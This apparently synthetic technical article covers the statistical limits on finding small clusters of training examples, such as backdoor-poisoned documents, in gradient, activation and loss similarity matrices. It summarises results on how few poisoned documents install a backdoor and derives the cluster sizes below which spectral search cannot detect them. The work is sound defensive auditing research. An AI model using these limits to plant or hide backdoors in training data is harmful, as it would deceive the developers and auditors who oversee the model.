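# Statistical limits on finding small behavioural clusters in training-data similarity graphs

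## The search problem and the quantities that decide it

A large language model learns its behaviour from training examples, which can be web pages, conversations or single next-word predictions. Most of what a model can do depends on enormous numbers of examples, but some of it depends on very few. An attacker may slip a few hundred documents into the data to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as an odd phrase. A narrow skill may also depend on a small set of texts. One way to look for such sets is to measure how similarly the model treats each pair of examples, then search for a group whose members are more alike than expected by chance.

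Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on versions of that last step since the 1980s, often with social networks or gene data in mind. They have proved how large and how distinct a hidden group must be for a given method, or any method, to find it. These proofs concern idealised data and don't establish how closely real training data resemble it.

An auditor has a trained model and n training examples. Among them there may be a behavioural cluster, a set of m examples that teach or use the same behaviour. The auditor does not know the behaviour, which examples belong to the cluster, or the value of m.

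### Four examples worked by hand

A toy model has four parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and four training examples. Example A continues "2, 3, 4" with "5". B continues "17, 18, 19" with "20". C completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and D closes a bracket in a line of code. The model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicted the right continuation. The example's gradient lists how fast that loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A has the gradient (3, 4, 0, 0), B has (8, 6, 0, 0), C has (0, 0, 5, 0) and D has (0, 0, 0, 2). The two counting examples have nonzero entries for the same two parameters, while C and D each have a nonzero entry for a different parameter.

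B's gradient is twice as long as A's, but it points in nearly the same direction. To compare directions alone, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up, and divide by both lengths. For A and B this gives (3×8 + 4×6)/(5×10) = 0.96, their cosine similarity. Every other pair gets 0. The full table is the similarity matrix, also known as the kernel matrix, K:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
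| A | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One can also draw it as a similarity graph, with a node for each example and an edge whose weight is the similarity.

An eigenvector of K is a list of numbers, one per example, that multiplication by K only scales by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The multiplication replaces each example's number with the sum of all the numbers, weighted by similarity to that example. The list (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) is an eigenvector because A's new number is 0.71 + 0.96×0.71, which is 1.96 times the old one, and the same is true for B. Since 1.96 is the largest eigenvalue of this table, this is the leading eigenvector, and its large entries mark A and B.

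Spectral clustering turns that observation into a procedure. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes a version that builds the similarity graph, computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from it, uses each example's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on the coordinates. The matrix is the graph Laplacian, whose informative eigenvectors have the smallest eigenvalues rather than the largest, but the idea is the same. Von Luxburg proves that if a graph consists of separate pieces with no edges between them, the pieces' indicator vectors, which are 1 for members and 0 for everything else, span the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Real similarity graphs don't separate this cleanly, because every pair of examples has some accidental similarity. With enough of it, the eigenvectors no longer identify any clusters.

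*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) tried the method on a real network. The researchers took 10,000 next-word predictions that the smallest Pythia model (19 million non-embedding parameters) got right with confidence, computed a gradient for each, and used spectral clustering to sort them into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters, though not all, showed a coherent behaviour. One contained cases of counting upward, even though the predicted numbers differed. The researchers used gradients because if a model uses the same internal parts on two examples, the gradients for those parts should be similar, and if it uses different parts, the gradients should hardly overlap. They call this proxy crude. Clustering also puts each prediction in exactly one group, which assumes that a single skill produced it. They think this assumption is probably unrealistic.

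An activation vector is the main alternative to a gradient. It lists the values of the network's internal units as the network processes an example, so it records what the model computed rather than how the example would change the model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes spectral clustering on activations for 8,192 samples. The researchers judged it intractable for 100,000 samples and switched to a simpler algorithm. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, from about 50 million at n = 10,000 to about 500 billion at n = 1,000,000.

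### How few examples it takes

Deliberate poisoning experiments give good evidence of how small a cluster the auditor should be ready for, because the experimenters choose the number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, producing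 72 models.

The team measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and compared the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model.

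Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) similarly found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that flags dangerous biology questions, whether the training set held roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. On an internal Anthropic classifier, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test inputs with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 with 128, though each count was tested in only one training run.

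The figure of 250 may not apply to every behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 72-model study, limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

The number of poisoned examples does not alone determine how strong a backdoor is. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists from a "teacher" model instructed to answer in German, each paired with a prompt containing the name Michael. The model never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists from the same teacher without the instruction, paired with other names or none, and the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The clean data strengthened the backdoor, apparently because the contrast tied German to the name, though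 a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. More clean data may therefore make a cluster more potent while also making it a smaller share of the dataset an auditor has to search. An auditor who tests suspicious examples by training a model on them alone may also see no effect.

### The planted-cluster model

To calculate what a search can find, one needs a model of the similarities themselves. The simplest has a single hidden group and otherwise only noise. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Information Limits for Recovering a Hidden Community*, define it as follows. Choose m of the n examples at random to be the cluster. For each pair inside the cluster, draw the similarity from one distribution; for every other pair, draw it from another. All draws are independent. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, and one subtracts the background average, the entry of K for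 examples i and j is

K_ij = ρ + s·z_ij if both belong to the cluster, and K_ij = s·z_ij otherwise,

where the z_ij are independent standard normal noise. The excess similarity ρ is how much higher the average similarity is inside the cluster than between unrelated examples. The similarity noise s is the standard deviation of similarity between unrelated examples. Only the ratio ρ/s matters, since multiplying the whole table by a constant changes nothing.

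The stochastic block model covers graphs without weights, where an edge is either present or absent. Abbe and Sandon (2015), in *Community detection in general stochastic block models*, define it for any number of groups, with the chance of an edge between two nodes depending only on their groups. With one dense group against a uniform background, it is the planted-cluster model for unweighted graphs. But Abbe and Sandon assume, as is common in this literature, that every group keeps a fixed share of the nodes as the graph grows, while a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share. Hajek and colleagues allow the group's share to shrink towards zero, so their results fit the auditor's problem better.

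Suppose m = 250 examples, as in the poisoning experiments, are hidden among n = 10,000, the size of the Pythia experiment, or among n = 1,000,000. Suppose also that the excess equals the noise, with ρ = s = 0.02, a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured on any network. Even a million is modest for a training set. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones in the study by Souly and colleagues, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would have been trained on about 155 million documents.

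In the planted-cluster model, a pair inside this cluster is on average one standard deviation more similar than an unrelated pair. About 16% of unrelated pairs exceed the cluster's average similarity by chance. At n = 10,000, that is nearly 8 million unrelated pairs above the average, compared with about 15,600 pairs from the cluster. At n = 1,000,000, it is 79 billion, compared with the same 15,600. Listing the most similar pairs therefore won't reveal the cluster. Drawing an edge between every pair above this average would produce a stochastic block model with edge probabilities of 50% inside the cluster and 16% elsewhere.

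The evidence that an example belongs to the cluster lies in the sum of its similarities to all the others. Membership raises the expected sum by 249 × 0.02, or about 5. The standard deviation of the noise in the sum grows with the square root of n, from 2 at n = 10,000 to 20 at n = 1,000,000. Each of the same 250 examples therefore stands out by 2.5 standard deviations in the smaller search but only a quarter of one in the larger. This ratio, ρm/(s√n), is the signal ratio λ, which in the simplest model must exceed 1 for the leading eigenvector to carry information about the cluster. A cluster of fixed size gets harder to find as n grows, whereas one that kept its share of the data would get easier, because m would grow faster than √n.

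Another model describes the vectors rather than their similarities. Background vectors scatter around a common mean with a spread of σ in each coordinate, the noise level. Cluster members scatter in the same way around their own mean, which lies at a distance Δ, the separation, from the background mean. The parameters of the two models correspond roughly. The cosine similarity between random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so pure noise in 2,500 dimensions would give s = 0.02. An excess similarity of 0.02 then corresponds to a separation of about 7σ, which is small compared with the distance of about 71σ between two random background vectors.

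The vector model is closer to what an auditor has. The planted-cluster model assumes that similarities are independent, but similarities computed from vectors are not. If A closely resembles B and B closely resembles C, then A must resemble C to some degree. The planted-cluster model also assumes a featureless background, whereas real text is full of groups unrelated to the one the auditor wants. The model's theorems are exact, but they are proved only under these assumptions.

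### Detecting, recovering and naming

"Finding" a cluster can mean several things. One is detection, which Wu and Xu (2018), in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, define as deciding whether the data hold a cluster or only noise, with a chance of error that vanishes as n grows. In the running example at n = 10,000, the cluster raises the average of all 50 million similarities by about 0.000012, which is 4.4 times the random error of that average. Someone who knew the background average precisely enough could use this shift to detect the cluster without identifying any of its members, but in practice nobody knows the background that well.

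Recovery means identifying the cluster's members. Wu and Xu define three levels: correlated recovery, when the answer beats random guessing; almost exact recovery, when the expected number of mistakes becomes negligible relative to the cluster's size; and exact recovery, when every example is classified correctly. Theorems about "weak recovery" can guarantee very different things because papers define the term differently. Hajek and colleagues use it for nearly complete recovery, while Abbe and Sandon use it for doing better than chance and give "detection" as a synonym.

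A partial list may well be enough for the auditor. If a method returned 200 of the 250 poisoned documents with a few dozen innocent ones, anyone who read them would notice the trigger. Hajek and colleagues also prove that whenever exact recovery is possible, a nearly complete list can be made exact with little extra computation, by scoring each example on its similarity to the recovered members. Their theory assumes that m and both distributions are known, so an auditor would have to estimate them or try a range of values.

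The theorems cover only the recovery of a list of row numbers, so identifying the behaviour that the members share is a separate task. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) illustrates the work involved. The method breaks training gradients down into components without any labels, then scores each component for coherence, which is high when the documents that activate it have very similar gradients. Of 500 components, 5 scored above 0.5 and 457 scored below 0.1. The top five were short factual questions, grammar editing, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. These are kinds of task, so the components grouped documents by how the model responds rather than by subject. Two other components captured a habit of replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction came without any content, which someone reading those documents for a common topic could easily have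 missed.

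## Building the similarity matrix from gradients, activations or losses

The excess similarity ρ and the similarity noise s depend on the training data, but also on what the auditor records about each example, how they process and compress those records, and which similarities they keep. Because the signal ratio is ρm/(s√n), any choice that doubles ρ/s helps as much as doubling the cluster size m.

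### Activations and gradients

Activations take the least compute to record. The auditor runs the model once on each example and averages a chosen layer's activation vectors over the tokens, which gives a vector of a few thousand numbers. A gradient also requires a backward pass and has one entry per parameter.

A short calculation connects the two. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices W that multiply an activation vector a to produce an output y = Wa. Let e be the error signal, the list of how fast the loss would change if each entry of y moved. For a single token, the gradient G for W is the table of all products of an entry of e with an entry of a. Multiplying two such tables entry by entry and adding up gives

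⟨G, G′⟩ = (a·a′)(e·e′).

For one token and one layer, gradient similarity is activation similarity times error-signal similarity. Suppose these two similarities vary independently and each averages zero between unrelated examples. Then the excesses ρ multiply, as do the noise levels s, so ρ/s for gradients is ρ/s for activations times ρ/s for error signals. Gradients therefore separate the cluster better than activations if ρ/s for error signals is above 1, and worse if it is below 1. This is only a guide, because with many tokens and layers the products add up in more complicated ways.

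The error signal depends on the continuation in the training text and on how badly the model predicted it. Suppose two examples ask the same question about treating a burn, and one gives good advice and the other bad. Their activations are identical until the replies diverge, but their error signals differ starting with the prediction of the first differing word. If the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, the error signal is small, and its direction reflects the small mistakes that remain.

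Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested how much gradient similarity depends on the reply. They reworded 988 prompt-reply pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, then checked which of five similarly worded candidates, including the original, had the gradient closest to each reworded pair's. When another model had paraphrased both prompt and reply, the original had the closest full gradient 99.3% of the time. When they paraphrased only the prompt and let the fine-tuned model write a new reply, this fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Examples with the same request but different replies may therefore have little excess similarity in a gradient kernel.

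Using every parameter isn't necessarily best, because parameters unrelated to the behaviour add to s without adding to ρ. On the harder test, Hinterleitner and colleagues got an average of 25.6% from the gate projection matrices of the feed-forward layers and 19.8% from the value matrices of the attention layers. A subset of matrices chosen greedily, one at a time, beat both the full gradient and a random compression of it, but choosing the subset required pairs of examples already known to match.

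Low-rank adapters are another way to restrict the gradient. These are pairs of thin matrices that developers often train during fine-tuning with the original weights frozen. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. Adapter gradients take much less storage, but whether they raise or lower ρ/s depends on how much of the behaviour the adapters capture.

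### Gradients rescaled by curvature

Influence functions estimate how the model's loss on one example would change if training had left out another. Up to sign, the score for two examples with gradients g and g′ is gᵀH⁻¹g′, where H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Plain gradient similarity replaces H with the identity matrix. Dividing by the curvature shrinks the high-curvature directions, which many examples tend to share, and enlarges the low-curvature ones. If the background's accidental similarity comes mostly from high-curvature directions and the cluster's similarity from lower-curvature ones, s falls by more than ρ. Whitening works the same way but divides by the background's variance instead of the curvature.

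H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) compared approximations on data where they knew the right answer. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact, and kept the test sentences that only the model with the full data got right. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained it. Plain gradient similarity did worst throughout. K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer from the correlations of its activations and error signals, did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which uses the correlations of compressed gradients, did best on facts.

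The results varied by behaviour. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the misses were related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues searched with a known query and did no clustering, so their figures can be used to rank the kernels but not to find each kernel's ρ/s. Rescaling also uses more memory. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, puts the memory for uncompressed K-FAC at many times that of the model's parameters.

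### Losses that rise and fall together

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare examples without computing a gradient for each one. They change the trained weights slightly, many times over, in ways that keep the overall loss low. Each time they record the loss on every example. Two examples are similar if their losses rise and fall together. Formally, the loss kernel is a covariance,

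K(z, z′) = Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z with weights w. The weights come from a distribution proportional to exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w\*‖²/2), where L is the total training loss and w\* the trained weights. A larger β penalises high loss more strictly, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w\*. The normalised form divides by the two standard deviations, R(z, z′) = K(z, z′)/√(K(z, z)K(z′, z′)), which is the correlation between the two losses.

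Adam and colleagues sample the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Sampling starts at w\*, and each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small random batch of training data, pulls them back towards w\* and adds random noise. They discard the early steps and run the model on all n examples at every step they keep.

For small weight changes, the loss on an example z shifts by about g·(w − w\*), where g is the gradient of that loss at w\*. K(z, z′) is therefore roughly gᵀCg′, where g′ is the gradient for z′ and C is the covariance of the weight changes. If the total loss were exactly quadratic with curvature H, C would be (βH + γI)⁻¹ and the loss kernel would be a damped influence score. Real loss surfaces have many flat directions, so H has no inverse, and sampling avoids the need to invert it.

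Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their examples is exactly zero, though they concede that real networks may not separate tasks this completely. They tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. Among 10,000 inputs, half from each task, covariances between the tasks stayed close to zero. A two-dimensional map of the kernel showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster of divisions with a dividend of zero, for which the answer is always zero. If dividends were drawn uniformly, this third cluster would contain only about 50 inputs. A group that small needs ρ/s above 2 to reach a signal ratio of 1, so its members were probably very similar.

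The larger model was Inception-v1, an image classifier. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 ImageNet photographs, which took three hours on four A100 processors. Its groups broadly followed the WordNet hierarchy of categories, with dogs near other mammals and animals apart from objects. At low values of γ, an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its colours, and at high values they tended to share its category. In another test they trained the network with 1,000 randomly mislabelled images, which formed a cluster of their own. The variance of each image's loss alone distinguished mislabelled from normal images with an AUC of 0.958 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Poisoned text that a model has to memorise might stand out in the same way, but Adam and colleagues tested no language model on text.

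Noise in the output layer's weights moves the losses of all examples with the same label together, a confound that would matter for text. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly after ten sampling steps on an untrained network. For their ImageNet map, they deleted the links between images with the same label. In a language model, the label is the next token, so predictions of "the" might cluster together whatever skill they require. Gradients and activations have similar problems, which is why researchers often leave out the output layer.

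Computing time also sets a minimum for s. The ImageNet kernel used 15 chains with 500 draws each, so every image had a list of 7,500 losses. Even with independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated lists would vary by about 1/√7,500, or 0.012. The real figure is higher because successive draws resemble each other.

### Centring, unit length and shared directions

Suppose the toy model with the two counting examples had a fifth parameter, and every example's gradient had an entry of 10 for it. A's gradient becomes (3, 4, 0, 0, 10) and C's becomes (0, 0, 5, 0, 10). The similarity of A and B falls only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the similarities of unrelated pairs rise from 0 to between 0.63 and 0.88, depending on the lengths of their gradients. The shared entry therefore removes most of ρ and adds noise.

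Centring fixes this by subtracting the average vector from every example. In a set of thousands, the average would consist mostly of the shared 10, so subtracting it would roughly restore the original similarities. It would also remove a fraction m/n of the cluster's own displacement, which is only 2.5% for 250 examples among 10,000.

Centring leaves some of the shared component behind if examples contain different amounts of it, for instance because some are much longer than others. The auditor can then find the unit vector v along which the centred vectors vary most, and replace each vector x with x − (v·x)v. This lowers s if v accounts for much of the accidental similarity. It also multiplies ρ by sin²θ, where θ is the angle between v and the cluster's displacement. ρ barely changes if the two are nearly perpendicular, but if the cluster itself produced v, removing v also removes the cluster's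 displacement. The auditor should therefore read the examples that lie furthest along v before removing it.

Scaling every vector to unit length stops a few very large gradients from dominating the matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled theirs for this reason, but when they traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia back to their sources, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. An auditor who mixes long and short documents might similarly find a cluster of fragments.

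### Compression and effective dimension

One full gradient of the model that Hinterleitner and colleagues used takes 4.7 GB, so 10,000 would take 47 TB. The usual remedy is random projection, which shrinks each gradient from d entries to k by multiplying it by the same k-by-d table P of random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. For two unit vectors u and v, the similarity after projection, Pu·Pv, is a sum of k terms, each with mean (u·v)/k and variance of about 1/k². The sum therefore has mean u·v and a standard deviation of about 1/√k. Compression leaves ρ unchanged on average but raises the noise from s to √(s² + 1/k).

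If the background has equal noise in all d directions, s² is 1/d, and ρ/s shrinks by the factor

√(k/(k + d)), which is about √(k/d) when k is much smaller than d.

In the running example, s = 0.02 corresponds to d = 2,500. Compressing to k = 100 would cut ρ/s to a fifth, and the signal ratio at n = 10,000 would fall from 2.5 to 0.5.

For a gradient with 1.2 billion entries the same formula looks hopeless, since even k = 25,000 would leave less than half a percent of the original ratio. But real gradients don't have equal noise in every direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the background vectors and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The inner product of two unrelated centred vectors has variance tr Σ², and each vector has an average squared length of tr Σ. If the lengths don't vary much, the standard deviation of their cosine similarity is about √(tr Σ²)/tr Σ. This equals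 1/√d_eff, where

d_eff = (tr Σ)²/tr Σ²

is the effective dimension. It equals d when all d directions have the same variance, and 100 when 100 directions share all the variance equally.

A gradient kernel with s = 0.02 therefore has an effective dimension d_eff of 2,500, however many parameters the model has. Random projection to k dimensions then multiplies ρ/s by √(k/(k + d_eff)), so compressing to k = 25,000 would reduce it by only about 5%.

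The drawback is that vectors with a low effective dimension are noisy to begin with. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports on activations from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with a 2,880-entry vector for each sentence of the model's reasoning. The first 100 principal components held 77.84% of the variance. The effective dimension is therefore at most about 165, and s is at least 0.08 if the vectors have similar lengths. A cluster would need four times the excess similarity of the running example to have the same ρ/s.

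Compression can also lose more than the formula suggests, for instance if the auditor keeps only the leading principal components. The displacement of 250 examples among 10,000 with ρ = 0.02 adds only about 0.05% to the total variance, while the 100 components kept for gpt-oss-20b each accounted for 0.78% on average. Compression could therefore discard the displacement unless it lay along one of the kept directions.

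Rescaling by curvature after compression is also risky. Random projection mixes the noisiest directions into every new coordinate, and if those directions outnumber the coordinates, no later rescaling can separate them. Researchers often justify projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that distances between points are approximately preserved. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that this guarantee doesn't extend to scores involving an inverted matrix. They prove that without damping, k must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix to preserve all the scores, and for large models that rank is typically about n. Adding a constant γ to every curvature h_j lowers the requirement to a multiple of the sum of h_j/(h_j + γ), which is roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds γ. Confusingly,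 this sum is also called the effective dimension. In their experiments on small image models, setting k to 10 to 100 times this sum was enough.

All the examples must also go through the same random table. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a paper on another software library, requires the same random seed for all gradients to be compared, even if different machines compute them. If the seeds differed, two cluster members processed on different machines would lose their excess similarity.

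### Full matrix or nearest-neighbour graph

At four bytes per number, each entry in the neighbour graph takes eight bytes because it stores an index and a weight.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, 1.2 billion parameters | 47 TB | 4,700 TB |
| Gradients compressed to k = 25,000 | 1 GB | 100 GB |
| Full similarity matrix | 400 MB | 4 TB |
| 50 nearest neighbours per example | 4 MB | 400 MB |

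*LoRIF* (2026) shrinks the compressed gradients further by approximating each layer's table as a product of thin matrices. A 64-by-64 table has 4,096 entries, but a rank-one approximation, a single column times a single row, needs only 128.

An auditor can work with the full similarity matrix K without storing it. If the rows of X are the compressed vectors, then K = XXᵀ, and the auditor can compute Kv for any vector v as X(Xᵀv). Programs that find leading eigenvectors need only such products, so 100 GB is enough for a million examples.

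The nearest-neighbour graph is much smaller, but it keeps only the strongest similarities. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the planted-cluster model, about 12 of a cluster member's 50 nearest neighbours would be fellow members at n = 10,000, compared with one by chance. Giving every remaining link the same weight would lower the signal ratio from 2.5 to about 1.8. At n = 1,000,000, a member's 50 neighbours would include an average of 0.5 fellow members, and equal weighting would lower the ratio from 0.25 to 0.07. In a much tighter cluster with ρ = 5s, nearly all 50 neighbours would be members even among a million examples. The graph therefore suits clusters of near-copies, but a cluster like the running example needs the full matrix because its evidence is spread thinly over many pairs.

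### Measured differences between the kernels

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), clustering examples by their losses recovered skills more accurately than clustering them by activations. The examples were logic puzzles in which each letter is defined in terms of another, as in "b = not y". The five skills were working out the first, second, third, fourth or fifth letter in the chain, so examples of different skills look much alike. Clustering 500 puzzles by the trained model's activations recovered the skills with 38.4% accuracy, and activations from before that training gave about 25%. Chen and colleagues then trained the model ten times on different mixtures of skills and recorded each puzzle's loss at 120 points in every run. Clustering the puzzles by these 1,200 losses gave 61.0% accuracy.

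This advantage may not carry over to ordinary text. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clustered English tokens by how their loss changed during training and found only one skill, the fairly simple one of continuing nouns that span several tokens. It found more skills after splitting each change in loss into separate components.

Gradients can separate large, distinct groups very well. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) clustered randomly projected gradients of maths solutions written by two AI models. The clusters matched the models that wrote the solutions with an F1 score of 98.7%. But the experiment included no small groups and did not compare gradients with activations.

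Activations work well when the auditor can already describe the behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that was half benign and half harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They scored each example by how far its activations pointed along a direction representing a trait such as "evil", removed the top scorers and retrained. In many settings this worked about as well as influence functions, and it took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The most effective method combined the two by using gradients to measure each example's influence on the trait direction.

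Gradients are more useful when nobody can say what the harmful examples have in common. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that filtering by influence changed a model's misbehaviour more than filtering by visible traits, such as how wrong or assertive the advice was. The researchers couldn't work out what made the influential examples influential. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, so an auditor should compute the kernel on the model under investigation rather than on a substitute.

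Searching the text directly sometimes works better. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, a keyword search found the reflexive sentences with 100% precision, compared with 30% for the best gradient method. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase might also be easier to find this way.

### Estimating ρ and s from known examples

An auditor who already has a few related examples can measure ρ and s before processing the whole dataset. Suppose they have found ten poisoned documents. They need three averages: w, the similarity among the ten; c, the similarity between the ten and a random sample of other examples; and b, the similarity between random pairs from that sample. The excess is then

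ρ ≈ w − 2c + b.

The middle term corrects for documents that resemble everything, as very short ones might. If w = 0.05, c = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the excess is 0.02. In the vector model, the excess also estimates the squared separation, Δ². The standard deviation across the random pairs estimates s, and 1/s² estimates the effective dimension, which helps in choosing k.

Ten documents form 45 pairs. If the pairs were independent, w would have an error of about s/√45, or 0.003 in the running example. But each document appears in nine pairs, so the true error may be larger. The auditor can check this by leaving out one document at a time and seeing how much the estimate changes. The estimate may also be too high, because the documents someone finds first are often the most obvious and may resemble each other more than the rest of the cluster does. The auditor can also check the distribution of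 similarities among the random pairs, since a long tail of high values suggests that the background has clusters of its own.

Repeating the measurement for different layers, sets of parameters and kernels shows which gives the highest ρ/s, although the highest value will be partly due to chance. Even if the ten documents had no excess similarity, the best of 30 independent kernels would show a ρ/s of about 0.3, so it is worth keeping a few known documents aside to check the final choice.

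## Calculating the smallest cluster an eigenvector can reveal

An auditor with rough values for ρ, s and n can quickly calculate the smallest cluster that the leading eigenvector of K can reveal. This is worth doing before computing a million gradients, because often the eigenvector would reveal nothing.

### The cluster's eigenvalue and the noise band

In the planted-cluster model, K is a table of noise plus a second table that holds ρ for each pair of cluster members and zero for all other pairs.

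When the table contains only the excess similarities, one of its eigenvectors is the list with 1 for every cluster member and 0 for every other example. Multiplying this list by the table changes each member's number to the sum of m copies of ρ and leaves the other numbers at 0, so the eigenvalue is ρm. In the running example, this is 250 × 0.02 = 5, whatever the value of n.

The noise table has n eigenvalues, about half of them negative. The squares of a symmetric table's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its squared entries, which here is about n²s². The average squared eigenvalue is therefore about ns², so a typical eigenvalue is about s√n in size. If the noise entries are independent, the eigenvalues fill a band from −2s√n to 2s√n, with a density shaped like half an ellipse. The top of this band, the noise edge, is 4 at n = 10,000 and 40 at n = 1,000,000.

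A real similarity matrix differs from this model in two ways, both easy to correct. Cosine similarity puts a 1 in every diagonal entry, which adds 1 to every eigenvalue but doesn't change the eigenvectors. Unrelated examples may also have an average similarity above zero, which centring removes. Without centring, at n = 10,000, an average of only 0.001 adds an eigenvalue of about 10, twice the cluster's, whose eigenvector has nearly the same entry for every example.

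### Adding the cluster to the noise

The cluster becomes visible when ρm passes s√n, which is only half the noise edge, 2s√n. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) derive this limit in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*.

Let u be the cluster's list scaled to length 1, with 1/√m for each member and 0 for every other example. Let Z be the table of standard normal noise values, so that K = sZ + ρm·uuᵀ. If K has an eigenvector v with eigenvalue μ, then

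(sZ + ρm·uuᵀ)v = μv, which rearranges to v = ρm(u·v)(μI − sZ)⁻¹u.

Taking the inner product of both sides with u and cancelling u·v gives

1/(ρm) = Σ_k (u·e_k)²/(μ − ν_k),

where the ν_k and e_k are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the noise. Because the noise is unrelated to the cluster, u points in no special direction among the e_k, and each (u·e_k)² is about 1/n. The right-hand side is then simply the average of 1/(μ − ν_k) over the noise band. For a half-ellipse this average is

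G(μ) = (μ − √(μ² − 4s²n))/(2s²n).

Above the band, G is largest at the noise edge, where it equals 1/(s√n), and it falls as μ increases. The equation G(μ) = 1/(ρm) therefore has a solution above the edge only if ρm > s√n. In terms of the signal ratio, the condition is

λ = ρm/(s√n) > 1.

The leading eigenvalue is then μ = ρm + s²n/(ρm), or s√n(λ + 1/λ). The same formula for v gives the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and the cluster:

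(u·v)² = 1 − 1/λ².

An overlap of 1 means the eigenvector marks the members perfectly. If λ is below 1, the leading eigenvalue stays at the noise edge and the overlap tends to zero as n grows.

The extra term s²n/(ρm) accounts for the factor of two. The eigenvector can lean away from u towards examples that resemble the members by chance, which raises its eigenvalue above ρm. At λ = 1, this noise contributes half of the eigenvalue.

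Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved a similar result for a related problem in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and the jump at λ = 1 is now called the BBP transition after them. They considered M random vectors with N coordinates, where all but a few directions have a variance of 1. The largest eigenvalue of the measured covariance matrix separates from the rest only if some direction has a true variance above 1 + √(N/M). They wrote that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for this value, but the argument with G later provided one. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same limit for real-valued data.

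### The running example

With 250 members and ρ = s = 0.02, the formulas give:

| n | λ | Noise edge | Leading eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 0.84 |
| 40,000 | 1.25 | 8 | 8.2 | 0.36 |
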